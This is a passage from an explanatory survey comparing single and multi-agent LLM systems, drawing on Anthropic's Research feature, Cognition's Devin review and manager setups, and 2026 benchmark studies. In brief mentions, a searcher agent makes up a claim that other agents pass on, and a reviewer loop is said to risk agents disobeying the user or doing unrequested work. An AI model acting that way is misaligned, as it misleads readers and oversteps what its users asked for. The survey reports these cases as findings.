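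Single agents can now search for much longer, and recent comparisons on BrowseComp show a smaller gap between them and multi-agent systems. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic measured 83.7% for the best single agent and 86.6% for a multi-agent system. With Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, a team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 points more than the best single agent. Both are relative gains of about 3.4%. The 90.2% came from a different test, so these results don't show that the advantage has shrunk by that much. Scores above 90% also leave little room to improve, but the team of ten still cut the share of wrong answers from 9.5% to 6.4%. The clearer benefit was speed. Anthropic estimated that the team finished 5.9 times faster than a single agent with a budget of ten million tokens, though at a higher cost.

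A team of agents can also cost less than a single agent if the searchers run on a cheaper model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Anthropic now recommends using the expensive Claude Fable 5 mainly as a planner. With Sonnet 5 agents doing the searching, the system reached 96% of Fable 5's own performance on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. This saving comes from the price difference between the models, so it is a reason to split even a task that would fit in one context.

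### Vague assignments

In early versions of the Research feature, the lead agent gave subagents short assignments such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Each had interpreted the assignment reasonably, but none had information about what the others were doing. Vague assignments also left gaps, which are harder to notice than duplicates because a topic that no subagent searched for doesn't appear in any report.

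Anthropic then prompted the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. For the chip shortage, an assignment might have named the years and industries to cover and explained that another subagent was handling car makers. The prompts also limited effort, since early agents had sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question. They set one agent and three to ten tool calls for finding a simple fact, two to four subagents for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Anthropic gives no figures for how much the fuller assignments helped.

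When a subagent tells the lead what it found and the lead retells it in the report, each retelling can lose or change something. Anthropic therefore also suggests that subagents save some kinds of results, such as code, reports and charts, to files and send the lead only a reference. In the board-member example, a subagent could save a table with a source for every name. This keeps the lead's context short and preserves the original wording, but it helps only if the lead or a later agent opens the file.

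Poor delegation was still a problem in late 2026. In *MULTILOOP*, Gottesman, Yona and colleagues (2026) tested an orchestrator with subagents on 890 questions from DeepSearchQA, a benchmark of difficult multi-step searches. All the agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The multi-agent system got 67.3% of the questions fully right and a single agent with the same search tools got 68.7%, a difference within the margin of error. A coding agent then studied the records of ten difficult questions and revised the harness over ten rounds, which raised the multi-agent system's score to 71.9%.

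The improvement came mostly from a new tool for downloading files and stricter instructions for the final answer. The subagents also took 250 steps per question instead of 152, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. The ten questions showed no drop in what Gottesman and colleagues call bad orchestration, which covers faults such as overly broad assignments, redundant subagents and dependent subtasks run in parallel. The coding agent was allowed to change any part of the harness, but it never changed the form of the subagents' reports to the orchestrator.

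### Why searchers can work apart

The board-member question suits parallel subagents because a subagent can find one company's directors without knowing another's. If two subagents look up the same company, they waste tokens but do no damage, because reading a web page doesn't change it. In the online shop, though, an agent that converts the database to cents changes what every other agent's code has to do. The searches also produce far more text than the lead needs. A subagent may read hundreds of pages and return one short list, so giving it a fresh context keeps most of that text out of the lead's context, and the handoff need not lose much. In 2025, Anthropic likewise judged multi-agent systems a poor fit for work with many dependencies between agents and considered most coding less suitable than research.

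In some searches, one step depends on the result of another. One DeepSearchQA question asks for the part number of the oil filter cap on the most expensive 2020 Toyota SUV whose battery has the same chemistry as the 2021 Toyota Aqua's. Before the revisions, Gottesman and colleagues' orchestrator guessed two SUVs and sent out parallel searches for their caps, although no agent had looked up the Aqua's battery. The revised version searched first for the battery's chemistry and the SUVs that matched it, then for the part. Of the nine questions that went from fully wrong to fully right, three improved because the revised orchestrator did dependent steps in order. On such questions, subagents still keep the lead's context short, but they can't save time by working in parallel.

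### What a short report leaves out

Even a list of ten names can leave out evidence that one of them is wrong. Suppose a company's website still lists a director who, according to a news report, resigned last week. A subagent that finds both sources may decide that the website is right and return ten names without mentioning the conflict. All ten then look equally certain to the lead, so it has no reason to check any of them. If another subagent has found the news report while researching a different company, the lead may notice the conflict, but it won't know which sources the first subagent compared.

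Information about source quality can be lost in the same way. Human testers found that Anthropic's early agents consistently chose content farms (websites that mass-produce articles to rank high in search results) over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. A summary of a content farm article can read just like a summary of a paper. Anthropic added advice on source quality to the prompts, and in its published example prompt it tells subagents to report to the lead agent problems such as speculation, marketing language and unnamed sources.

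*HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) builds such warnings into the report format. Each subtask's result includes a summary, references to the evidence, and a mark showing whether the question is resolved. If time runs out, it also lists what is still missing. This format makes it harder to omit a doubt by accident, but it only helps if the subagent has the doubt in the first place.

Without such a record, a reader of the finished report cannot tell how the system chose between conflicting sources. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) criticizes current research agents in general for this, and adds that readers cannot trace which passages influenced which claims.

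Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, counted how often such problems occur. They ran two research systems on 100 tasks each and had GPT-5 judge the full record of every run. Open Deep Research, which used GPT-5, ignored contradictions or relied too much on one source in 10 runs, and Step Deep Research, which used Step-3.5-Flash, did so in 23. Claims that the evidence did not support were more common, appearing in 25 and 80 runs respectively. Open Deep Research also drifted from the original request in 51 runs, compared with 7 for Step Deep Research. These counts cover whole runs and don't show which agent or handoff an error came from.

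### Errors in combining the reports

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors to individual agents in three open research systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, using 20 questions. A model checked a sample of each agent's sentences to see whether each one followed from what the agent had received and kept the right citations. An agent that accurately repeated a false claim it had received passed. The table gives the share of sampled sentences or passages with a mistake.

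| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a passage from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarising one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarising all documents from a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Writing a chapter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents were much more reliable with one document than with several. In MS-Agent, the weakest model, GPT-5 nano, summarized the single documents, so model strength does not explain the difference there. Model strength does seem to matter for the final report. AI-Q and MS-Agent use a strong model to write it, while TrajectoryKit runs every agent on gpt-oss-20b, the small model from the ledger experiment.

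Hirsch and colleagues then traced the faulty sentences in the finished reports backwards to find where each error arose. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors arose at the orchestrator, although the researcher agents under it made mistakes more than twice as often. The orchestrator's share was 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit. The method may overstate these shares because it stops at the first agent that fails the test. If a researcher agent invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. The automatic labels matched those of human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

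About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were claims unsupported by what the agent had read. The rest were missing or incomplete citations, or claims based on uncited notes, which may well be true but which the reader can't check. Some errors began with lower-level agents. In one case, a searcher made up a claim, and the researcher and the orchestrator both passed it on accurately, much as the agents in the ledger passed on a wrong balance.

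Giving the orchestrator original text reduced these errors. On 50 questions, Hirsch and colleagues replaced the researchers' notes in AI-Q with passages copied from the cited pages. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of correct citations rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The overall quality score hardly changed. An instruction not to use information without citations raised the share of supported claims by about as much. The gains are modest relative to standard errors of two to four points, but they are consistent with Anthropic's advice to pass on originals where possible.

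A system can also find the right answer and then discard it. *OrchestraBench* (2026) cites a result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, where at least one agent was right in 95.5% of cases but the combined answer was right in only 87.4%. Some of that gap was unavoidable, since an agent can pick the right option by luck and the orchestrator can't always tell which agent to believe. But *DynaFlow* (2026) examined failures on the same benchmark and found that correct intermediate results could be lost or overridden during verification or the final synthesis. In Gottesman and colleagues' experiment, two questions went from fully right to fully wrong after the revisions because the orchestrator got stuck in long rounds of checking.

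Agents can now spend a large part of their work on checking. Future of Being Human's *A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research* describes a June 2026 run in which Fable 5 used more than 80 agents and eight million tokens to write one research paper. By its own account, the model spent nearly half of those tokens on verification without being told to.

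## Devin: from one agent to one writer with helpers

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was at first more skeptical of multi-agent systems than Anthropic. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), by Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan, advised developers to avoid teams of agents by default. It appeared a day before Anthropic described its Research feature. Yan's reasons concern writing code, where one agent's choices limit what every other agent can do.

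### The Flappy Bird clone

Yan's example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes. An orchestrator assigns one subagent a moving background with pipes and hit boxes (the areas where contact counts as a collision) and another a bird that moves up and down. The first misinterprets its task and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. A final agent has to combine the two.

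Copying the original request into both assignments does not fully solve this, because the request is only part of what the orchestrator knows. By the time it divides a real job, it has usually exchanged several messages with the user and opened some files, and any of those details can change what a subtask means. Yan's first principle is therefore that agents should share context, including their full histories rather than single messages. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, jxnl.co's account of a session with Yan, compares the problem to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as it passes from person to person.

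Even two subagents that are given the full history can draw the bird and the background in different styles, because they work at the same time and neither has access to the other's drawing. Yan's second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results".

### Decisions that no assignment contains

The same thing can happen in the online shop. Suppose the checkout and invoice subagents both have the whole request and the orchestrator's full history. A customer gets 5% off a €10.10 item, which brings the price to 959.5 cents. The checkout code rounds up and charges €9.60, while the invoice code rounds down and prints €9.59. Both choices are reasonable, and each part passes its own tests. The orchestrator couldn't have passed on a rounding rule, because nobody had chosen one when it wrote the assignments. It could only have prevented the conflict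 by foreseeing the question.

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) measured how much damage such choices do when they conflict. Each of about 50 tasks asked for a Python class, which is a set of functions that share stored data. Two agents each wrote every other function, and a program joined the results. One agent was told to store data as lists and the other as dictionaries, which look items up by a key. Code written for one often fails with the other. For comparison, a single agent with no such instruction wrote the whole class. The experiment also varied how fully the task described each function, and whether the agents could see the constructor, the code that sets up the shared data. The table shows the average share of tests passed.

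| What the agents could see | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions and the constructor | 88.4% | 70.8% |
| Full descriptions only | 81.1% | 59.3% |
| Function names and inputs, and the constructor | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| Function names and inputs only | 44.8% | 24.9% |

Two agents did worse than one in every row, even when they had all the information that the single agent had. Chacón Sartori attributes this remaining gap to the difficulty of coordinating. But the two agents still had conflicting instructions when both could see the constructor, and the single agent had no such instruction, so the gap reflects both the split and those instructions. Two agents without conflicting instructions would probably clash less often. Full descriptions helped partly because many of them named the data structure, which both agents then tended to use whatever their instructions said.

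### One continuous thread

In 2025, Yan recommended using a single agent that does the parts one after another in one continuous context. The agent draws the background first, so it can follow its own earlier drawing decisions when it draws the bird. This is slower than working in parallel.

On very large jobs the context eventually overflows, so Yan proposed using a separate model to compress the history into its key details, events and decisions. Cognition had trained a small model for this, and Yan warned that the approach is hard to get right. This form of compaction can still lose context, but between earlier and later stages of one agent's work rather than between parallel agents. A summary can at least include decisions the agent has already made, such as the rounding rule.

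Yan also cited an older practice that had failed. In 2024, many coding tools, including Devin, had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file accordingly. The small model often misread the description because of slight ambiguities. By 2025, one model usually decided on an edit and made it in a single step.

Yan found read-only subagents more acceptable. One example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which at the time used subagents mainly to answer questions and never ran them in parallel with its own work. Like the searchers in Anthropic's Research feature, these subagents kept the main agent's context short and made no changes, but they could still return contradictory reports, according to jxnl.co.

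Human engineers handle conflicts by talking them through, but Yan thought the agents of 2025 could not do this reliably enough to outperform a single agent. Discussions like these require keeping track of what a colleague already knows and what they still need to be told. Yan expected agents to gain this ability as they got better at communicating with people.

### What Cognition revised in 2026

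By April 2026, Cognition was using several agents on one task. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) wrote that models had become better at using tools, recognising the limits of their own context and summarising it for others. Use of Devin in Cognition's largest enterprise segment had also grown about eightfold in six months, which left people short of time to plan, manage and review the work. Under Cognition's new rule, additional agents may contribute analysis, but only one agent writes.

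Yan still rejected swarms, in which many agents write in parallel or negotiate without a fixed structure, and called the unstructured kind "mostly a distraction". The objection from 2025 still applied, since parallel writers make choices about style and unusual cases that the others can't see. Yan acknowledged that large groups of agents had built a C compiler and a web browser, but argued that these projects have a simple, checkable measure of success, which most software lacks. It is much easier to test whether two parts of a compiler are compatible than whether two screens feel like the same product. Yan also said that few people had adopted swarms, but gave no figures comparing them with a single writer.

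Cognition does use the word "swarm" for one of its own products, Devin Security Swarm, announced in July 2026 (Cognition, 2026). Parallel agents search a project for security flaws, and the system then tries to reproduce each finding in an isolated environment. In Cognition's own benchmark, it found 36 of 50 known vulnerabilities, more than any other AI scanner tested. Most of the parallel work is reading, so it largely fits Yan's rule.

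### The review loop

Cognition's main example of a helper is Devin Review, a separate agent that reviews Devin's code. When Devin opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes to be checked before it joins the main code, Devin Review reads the changed lines and looks up whatever else it needs in the project. It is a clean-context reviewer, meaning it starts without Devin's conversation with the user or Devin's working history. It comments on suspected bugs, Devin edits the code in response, and the new version can trigger another review.

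Until February 2026, users copied comments between the two agents by hand, according to Cognition's *Closing the Agent Loop* (2026). Devin can now respond automatically to these comments, failed tests, and warnings from security scanners. The loop is meant to remove most bugs before a person reads the code, so that people can concentrate on things like architecture and product direction. It greatly increased Cognition's own spending on tokens. The process can also take a while, because the reviewer often finds new bugs in each round.

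Yan reported in April 2026 that Devin Review finds an average of two bugs per pull request written by Devin. About 58% of these bugs are severe, a category that includes logic errors, missing edge cases and security vulnerabilities. Yan says the loop works best when the two agents share no context beforehand, which seems to contradict the first principle from 2025.

Part of Yan's explanation is long-context degradation, since the coding agent may have been working for hours while the reviewer starts with only the changed code. The reviewer also has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it can question things the coding agent accepted. For example, the coding agent may have followed a user's request for an insecure design.

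Yan adds that agents have no egos to protect. Any bias shared by two copies of a model would come from training, which Yan assumes is of high quality. This is the weakest part of the explanation, because two copies of a well-trained model can still lack the same knowledge. If the model doesn't know about a quirk in a software library, a fresh context won't supply that fact.

The reviewer's lack of context also causes false alarms, so the loop needs a second step in which Devin checks the comments against its own context for the task. In the shop, a reviewer might flag the refund code as a bug because it converts the amount back to euros before calling the bank, while every other file uses whole cents. The coding agent has read the bank's documentation and can reject the comment. Without this filter, Yan writes, the agents may loop without making progress, disobey the user or do work that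 nobody requested. Yan says that models make reasonable judgements here with some dedicated prompting, but doesn't report how often Devin rejects a correct finding, which it might do because of the same mistaken assumption that caused the bug.

### What the two-bug figure leaves open

Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shared Devin's context, so readers can't tell how much the clean context contributed. A second look at the code might find many of the same bugs whatever context the reviewer has, and the review also uses extra tokens. Yan doesn't report the number of pull requests, the share of false alarms or who confirmed the bugs. Cognition has a commercial interest in both products, though the figure doesn't make Devin look good, since Devin wrote the bugs.

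Other companies' figures depend heavily on what counts as a finding. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, counts only bugs that someone later fixed, and its *Building Bugbot* reports about 0.5 of these per pull request. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reviewer for Codex commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. OpenAI chose to miss some bugs to avoid false alarms, so its reviewer would report less than Devin Review even on the same code.

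*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found that Devin had reviewed 76.5% of its own public pull requests that had a detectable AI review. The study didn't assess whether the review comments were correct.

### Tests of a fresh reviewer

The best evidence for starting a new conversation comes from Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues' *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026). They had models fix real software bugs and rate how likely their own fixes were to be correct, then used the projects' tests to see which fixes worked. They scored the ratings on a scale where 1 means every working fix got a higher rating than every failed one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Ratings given in a fresh context scored 0.99. The score fell to 0.92 when the model rated its fix later in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in one response.

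The models mostly erred by rating failed fixes too highly. When a model rated another model's fixes in the same formats, the score stayed at 0.99, so format alone does not explain the drop. The bias largely disappears in a new context, which partly supports Yan's point about egos. But the reviewers in a new context still received a description of the bug, so the test doesn't show that a reviewer should work without knowing the task.

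Models may also favour their own code because they recognise its style, and a fresh context would not prevent that. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested five widely used models and found little sign that they could recognise their own solutions. Claude Haiku at first seemed to prefer its own code, but that preference disappeared.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) directly compared different amounts of context, using Claude Opus 4.6. The test used 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct.

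| Reviewer | Score, all material | Score, code only |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 28.6% | 40.7% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 23.8% | 34.1% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% | 31.9% |

Only the difference between the fresh session and the second review in the same session was statistically reliable. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, but Song withdrew that claim after excluding a run with unverifiable records and finding that the fresh session had come first in only one of three runs. Reviews given only the work also scored higher than those that included the original request, as Yan would predict, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. The comparison with same-session reviews is also weaker because the fresh sessions wrote in English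 and the others in Korean. The errors were planted, so they didn't come from mistaken reasoning that a reviewer in the same session might still believe.

Whether a separate review helps depends on which model wrote the code and which model reviews it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave two models 116 programming problems. A reviewer then saw each problem and its draft solution, but could not run the code, and wrote a final version.

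| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably, which supports Yan's claim that a model can usefully review its own code. Claude Opus 4.7 made no such improvement. It had spent more than twice as long on its drafts, and Xiang and colleagues suggest that it had already caught most of what a reviewer could find. In one of the 13 broken drafts, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method with one that failed. The reviewer here had to submit a complete program, so it was in effect a second writer. In Cognition's loop, the reviewer only comments, and the coding agent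 can reject a bad suggestion.

None of these experiments reproduces Devin's situation, in which the coding agent's context holds hours of work, so the benefit Yan attributes to a shorter context has not been measured. It is plausible, though, given how models perform in other long contexts.

### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer with a clean context can still see more than the changed lines. OpenAI found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could explore the whole project and run code (Trębacz et al.). But adding context in advance can make reviews worse. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on pull requests in which human reviewers had already flagged problems. Given the changes and a short summary, the models found 15 to 31% of those problems. All eight did worse when Kumar added more information about the surrounding code and tests,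 although this lengthened the prompt only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens.

The difference may lie in who chooses the material. A reviewer that explores the project can follow up a particular suspicion, while material chosen in advance may leave out what the reviewer needs. *AACR-Bench* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from failed reviews in which an automatic search had supplied irrelevant code. Devin Review takes the more promising approach, since it starts with the changes and looks up the rest itself.

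The reviewer can also have general knowledge about a project without seeing the history of a task. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a review system run by the company GA technologies, whose reviewers all start without the orchestrator's conversation. One type of reviewer sees a short description of when each project rule applies and opens only the rules that seem relevant. In the shop example, a rule that the refund service takes euros would prevent the false alarm about the refund code.

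### An adviser that reads everything

Cognition's second kind of helper is a more capable, expensive model that a cheap, fast model doing the work can consult when it gets stuck. Yan calls this arrangement the "smart friend", and the helper in it needs the opposite treatment from the first kind. Cognition tried this in October 2025 with its own model SWE-1.5 as the writer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the adviser.

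The weaker model has to decide when to consult the adviser, and it may not recognise that a problem is too hard for it. Cognition's possible remedies include making it consult the adviser at least once per task, or always for certain jobs, such as resolving conflicts between two sets of changes. The weaker model also has to decide what to pass on, and if it selects only part of its context, it may leave out the detail the adviser most needs. Cognition found it better to copy the full context to the adviser and ask a broad question such as "what should I do?". Each consultation then takes more computation, because the adviser has to process the whole history.

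Even the full history contains only what the first model has looked at. Suppose that model requests an explanation for a failing refund test without having opened the bank's documentation. Yan writes that advisers in this position tend to make up theories. A good adviser would instead tell the first model to read the documentation and then resubmit its question. Cognition also encourages advisers to comment on problems elsewhere in the history, since the first model may not have identified them.

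SWE-1.5 was too weak for the arrangement because it was poor at judging when and what to ask. Its successor, SWE-1.6, did better but still fell short of what Cognition wanted. The method worked well with Claude and GPT models of similar strength, where each could consult the other on the kind of work the other did best. Yan reports gains on the hardest problems but gives no measurements.

The adviser and the reviewer probably need different context because they answer different questions. Advice about the next step depends on what the agent has already tried and what the user wants. The reviewer has to judge whether the finished code works regardless of its author's reasons, and knowing those reasons can make a faulty design look sensible. However, sharing everything with the adviser also passes on the first model's clutter and any mistaken conclusions in its context.

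### Managers and their children

Since March 2026, Devin has also been able to manage other Devins. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes how the main agent divides a large task among child agents, each of which works on its own virtual machine and can test its changes before reporting back. In November 2026 Cognition added Devin Bots, which can oversee software projects for days or weeks, according to Shao's *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* (2026). UA.News' *Cognition startup unveils Devin Bots tool for managing AI agents* reports that one bot can have a team of agents build an Android version of an iPhone app and update it as the original changes.

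This stretches the rule that only one agent writes, because the child agents write code at the same time. Unlike in a swarm, one manager divides the work and combines the results. Two child agents could still choose different rounding rules, and the manager would have to notice. Chacón Sartori's experiment suggests that it would need the full task description. An agent that merged two conflicting halves of a class passed 88.9% of tests with the full description, but only 52.7% with just the function names and inputs. A list of the detected conflicts did not improve either result. The full description may have worked so well because it let the merging agent rewrite the class, which would be much harder for a manager to do with a dozen large pieces of code.

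Yan describes several failures that Cognition had reduced through dedicated work but not fully solved by April 2026. Managers tended to give instructions that were too detailed, which Yan traces to training on small delegated tasks. This does harm when the manager doesn't know the code well. In the shop, a manager that has never opened the refund code might tell a child to send every amount in cents, and a child that does exactly that will cause the €2,000 refund. If the manager had only asked it to make refunds work with the new prices, the child could have read the bank's documentation and refunded the right amount. Anthropic's early lead agents had the opposite problem and gave assignments that were too short.

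Agents also assumed that their children shared their state. For example, a manager might convert the database on its own machine and then tell a child to "use the new price column". If the child's machine has a copy from before the conversion, that column doesn't exist there. The child may report the problem, or it may create its own column that differs from the manager's.

Finally, one child's discoveries didn't reach the others. Suppose the child working on refunds finds that the bank accepts only euros, while another child is building a tool that lets staff issue refunds by hand. The second child needs that fact immediately, but the first has no reason to know that the second exists. The first would have to report the discovery to the manager, which would have to recognise which other children needed it and pass it on. Agents did not do this by default, which Yan attributes to training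 environments that never required it.

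## One agent against several on the same research and coding benchmarks

Anthropic and Cognition based their advice on their own products, where models, tools and tasks changed along with the number of agents. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed only the method. They ran a single agent and four multi-agent methods on the same harness, OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, with the same two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Two of their four benchmarks test coding. Terminal Bench 2.1 consists of hard command-line tasks, and in NL2Repo Bench agents build a complete Python library from a written description. In Deep Research Bench II, agents write research reports, which are graded against points taken from experts' reports. AgentIF-OneDay consists of everyday assignments, some involving research or image editing.

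Splitting tasks among several agents mostly hurt performance on the coding benchmarks and mostly helped on the other two. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the steps of a task depend on one another.

### Steps that depend on one another

In their definition, step t depends on an earlier step i if

Q_t(a_t | o_t, H_t without x_i) < Q_t(a_t | o_t, H_t) − δ

where H_t is the history before step t, x_i is what the agent saw and did at step i, o_t is what it has just observed, a_t is the action it takes, and Q_t is the expected result of that action. In other words, removing step i from the history would make the action at step t worse by more than a threshold δ. Drawing an arrow from i to t for every such pair gives the task's dependency graph. An arrow is a bridge edge if the graph falls into two separate pieces without it.

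Suppose the owner of the online shop wants to ship abroad. The agent (1) lists the countries that customers order from, (2) looks up postage to those countries, (3) chooses a carrier using both results, (4) reads that carrier's documentation on tracking parcels, (5) writes a tracking page from it, and (6) tests the page against the documentation. The only arrow between the first three steps and the last three runs from step 3 to step 4, so that arrow is a bridge. A subagent could do steps 4 to 6 knowing only the carrier's name.

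Cutting there also reduces the text agents carry. If each step adds one unit of text, a single agent carries 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units over the whole task. With two agents, the first carries 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The second starts with the result of step 3 in its context, so it carries 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, for a total of 9. Yuan and colleagues prove that a cut at a bridge never raises this total. Their proof assumes someone knows the whole graph in advance and doesn't count the work of writing an assignment or the risk of a bad one.

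Suppose the tracking page has to appear in the language of every destination country. Step 5 then also needs the list from step 1, so the arrow from step 3 to step 4 is no longer a bridge. The definition is rather strict, since an orchestrator could send a list of countries as easily as the name of a carrier. But it would have to know at step 3 that step 5 will need the list.

### Looking for bridges during the work

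Yuan and colleagues' method, SAIGE, tries to find the bridges during the task. After each step, the agent estimates which later steps will use the result. If only one will, and the connection looks like a bridge, the agent starts a subagent for the work beyond the bridge. If the subagent fails, the agent records what went wrong and tries again, up to a limit. If the agent finds no bridge, it continues alone. This procedure shortens contexts but doesn't save time, because the agent waits for its subagent to finish.

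SAIGE also differs from the systems described so far in having each agent store its result when it finishes. Other agents look up stored results at the step where they need them, so the orchestrator doesn't have to guess everything a subagent will need. In the shipping example, the subagent that writes the tracking page could look up the list of countries if it realised that such a list might exist.

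The bridges are hard to predict. Tasks in AgentIF-OneDay had an average of 2.82 bridges, according to annotations that Yuan and colleagues made afterwards. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SAIGE's predictions scored 0.66, where 1 means predicting every real bridge and no false ones. The best of the other methods did about as well, although SAIGE predicted fewer false bridges. False bridges seemed to do more harm than missed ones, perhaps because they can leave a subagent waiting for information that never comes.

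### Coding tasks and research tasks

The other three methods split work more readily. TDAG creates a new subagent for each subtask and revises the plan as results arrive. DynTaskMAS builds a graph of subtasks and runs them in parallel where it can. In Graph-of-Agents, agents with different roles refine one another's answers, which the system then pools. No method could use more than four agents. Each table cell gives the score with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then with GPT-5.6 Luna.

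| Method | Terminal Bench 2.1 | NL2Repo Bench | Deep Research Bench II | AgentIF-OneDay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.71 / 77.11 | 48.74 / 54.06 | 51.49 / 52.75 | 53.57 / 62.25 |
| TDAG | 71.49 / 73.09 | 47.37 / 51.16 | 54.43 / 54.18 | 59.94 / 66.62 |
| DynTaskMAS | 68.27 / 71.89 | 44.15 / 52.27 | 53.44 / 54.05 | 65.85 / 67.18 |
| Graph-of-Agents | 67.47 / 69.07 | 41.04 / 45.38 | 48.40 / 50.92 | 52.67 / 62.83 |
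| SAIGE | 75.50 / 75.10 | 49.23 / 53.25 | 55.23 / 55.67 | 71.80 / 74.36 |

On the two coding benchmarks, the three generic methods did worse than the single agent in all twelve comparisons. SAIGE stayed within about two points of the single agent, as expected, since it can decide not to split a task. On research reports, SAIGE, TDAG and DynTaskMAS all beat the single agent, but Graph-of-Agents did worse than it with both models. So a team of agents can do worse than a single agent even on a task that divides well.

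Some of these differences are too small to trust. Yuan and colleagues report no error bars and describe repeated runs only for Terminal Bench, where they tried each task three times. The scores there correspond to 249 attempts, and SAIGE succeeded on three fewer than the single agent with DeepSeek and five fewer with Luna. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of a difference between two methods would be about four points. SAIGE's deficit would then be indistinguishable from chance, and TDAG's deficits of 5.2 and 4.0 points would be uncertain individually. Graph-of-Agents' deficits of 9.2 and 8.0 points are probably real. All the generic methods lost with both models, which makes the overall pattern more credible than any one gap, although every comparison used the same tasks.

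SAIGE's gains of 3.7 and 2.9 points on Deep Research Bench II could be partly due to chance. SAIGE also wrote much more than the single agent, 20 million tokens against 7 million with DeepSeek and 25 million against 9 million with Luna, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of splitting the task from the effect of more reasoning and longer drafts. With DeepSeek, SAIGE read 2,745 million tokens and the single agent read 2,805 million. TDAG read 3,895 million, far more than either, but scored slightly lower than SAIGE.

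AgentIF-OneDay gives the best evidence for splitting. SAIGE scored 18.2 points higher than the single agent with DeepSeek and 12.1 points higher with Luna, and it read slightly fewer tokens both times (185 million against 189 million with DeepSeek). It wrote only about a million more. In low-scoring runs, Yuan and colleagues found that single agents on the research and everyday tasks often stopped before they had finished and checked the work. Xia and colleagues saw the same in long searches. In the coding tasks, agents in teams more often got stuck waiting for one another.

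### Five designs with the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design while holding the prompts, tools and computing budget constant. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

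The study's preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), describes the five designs. One used a single agent. In the independent design, agents worked in parallel and their answers were joined without being compared. In another, an orchestrator assigned work to the agents and checked their results over several rounds. In the peer design, agents debated until they agreed. The hybrid design combined an orchestrator with some direct messages between agents. The table shows average success for three of the designs, and "about" marks figures calculated from a rounded relative change.

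| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Work of a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Hard searches in a fixed set of documents | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
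| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

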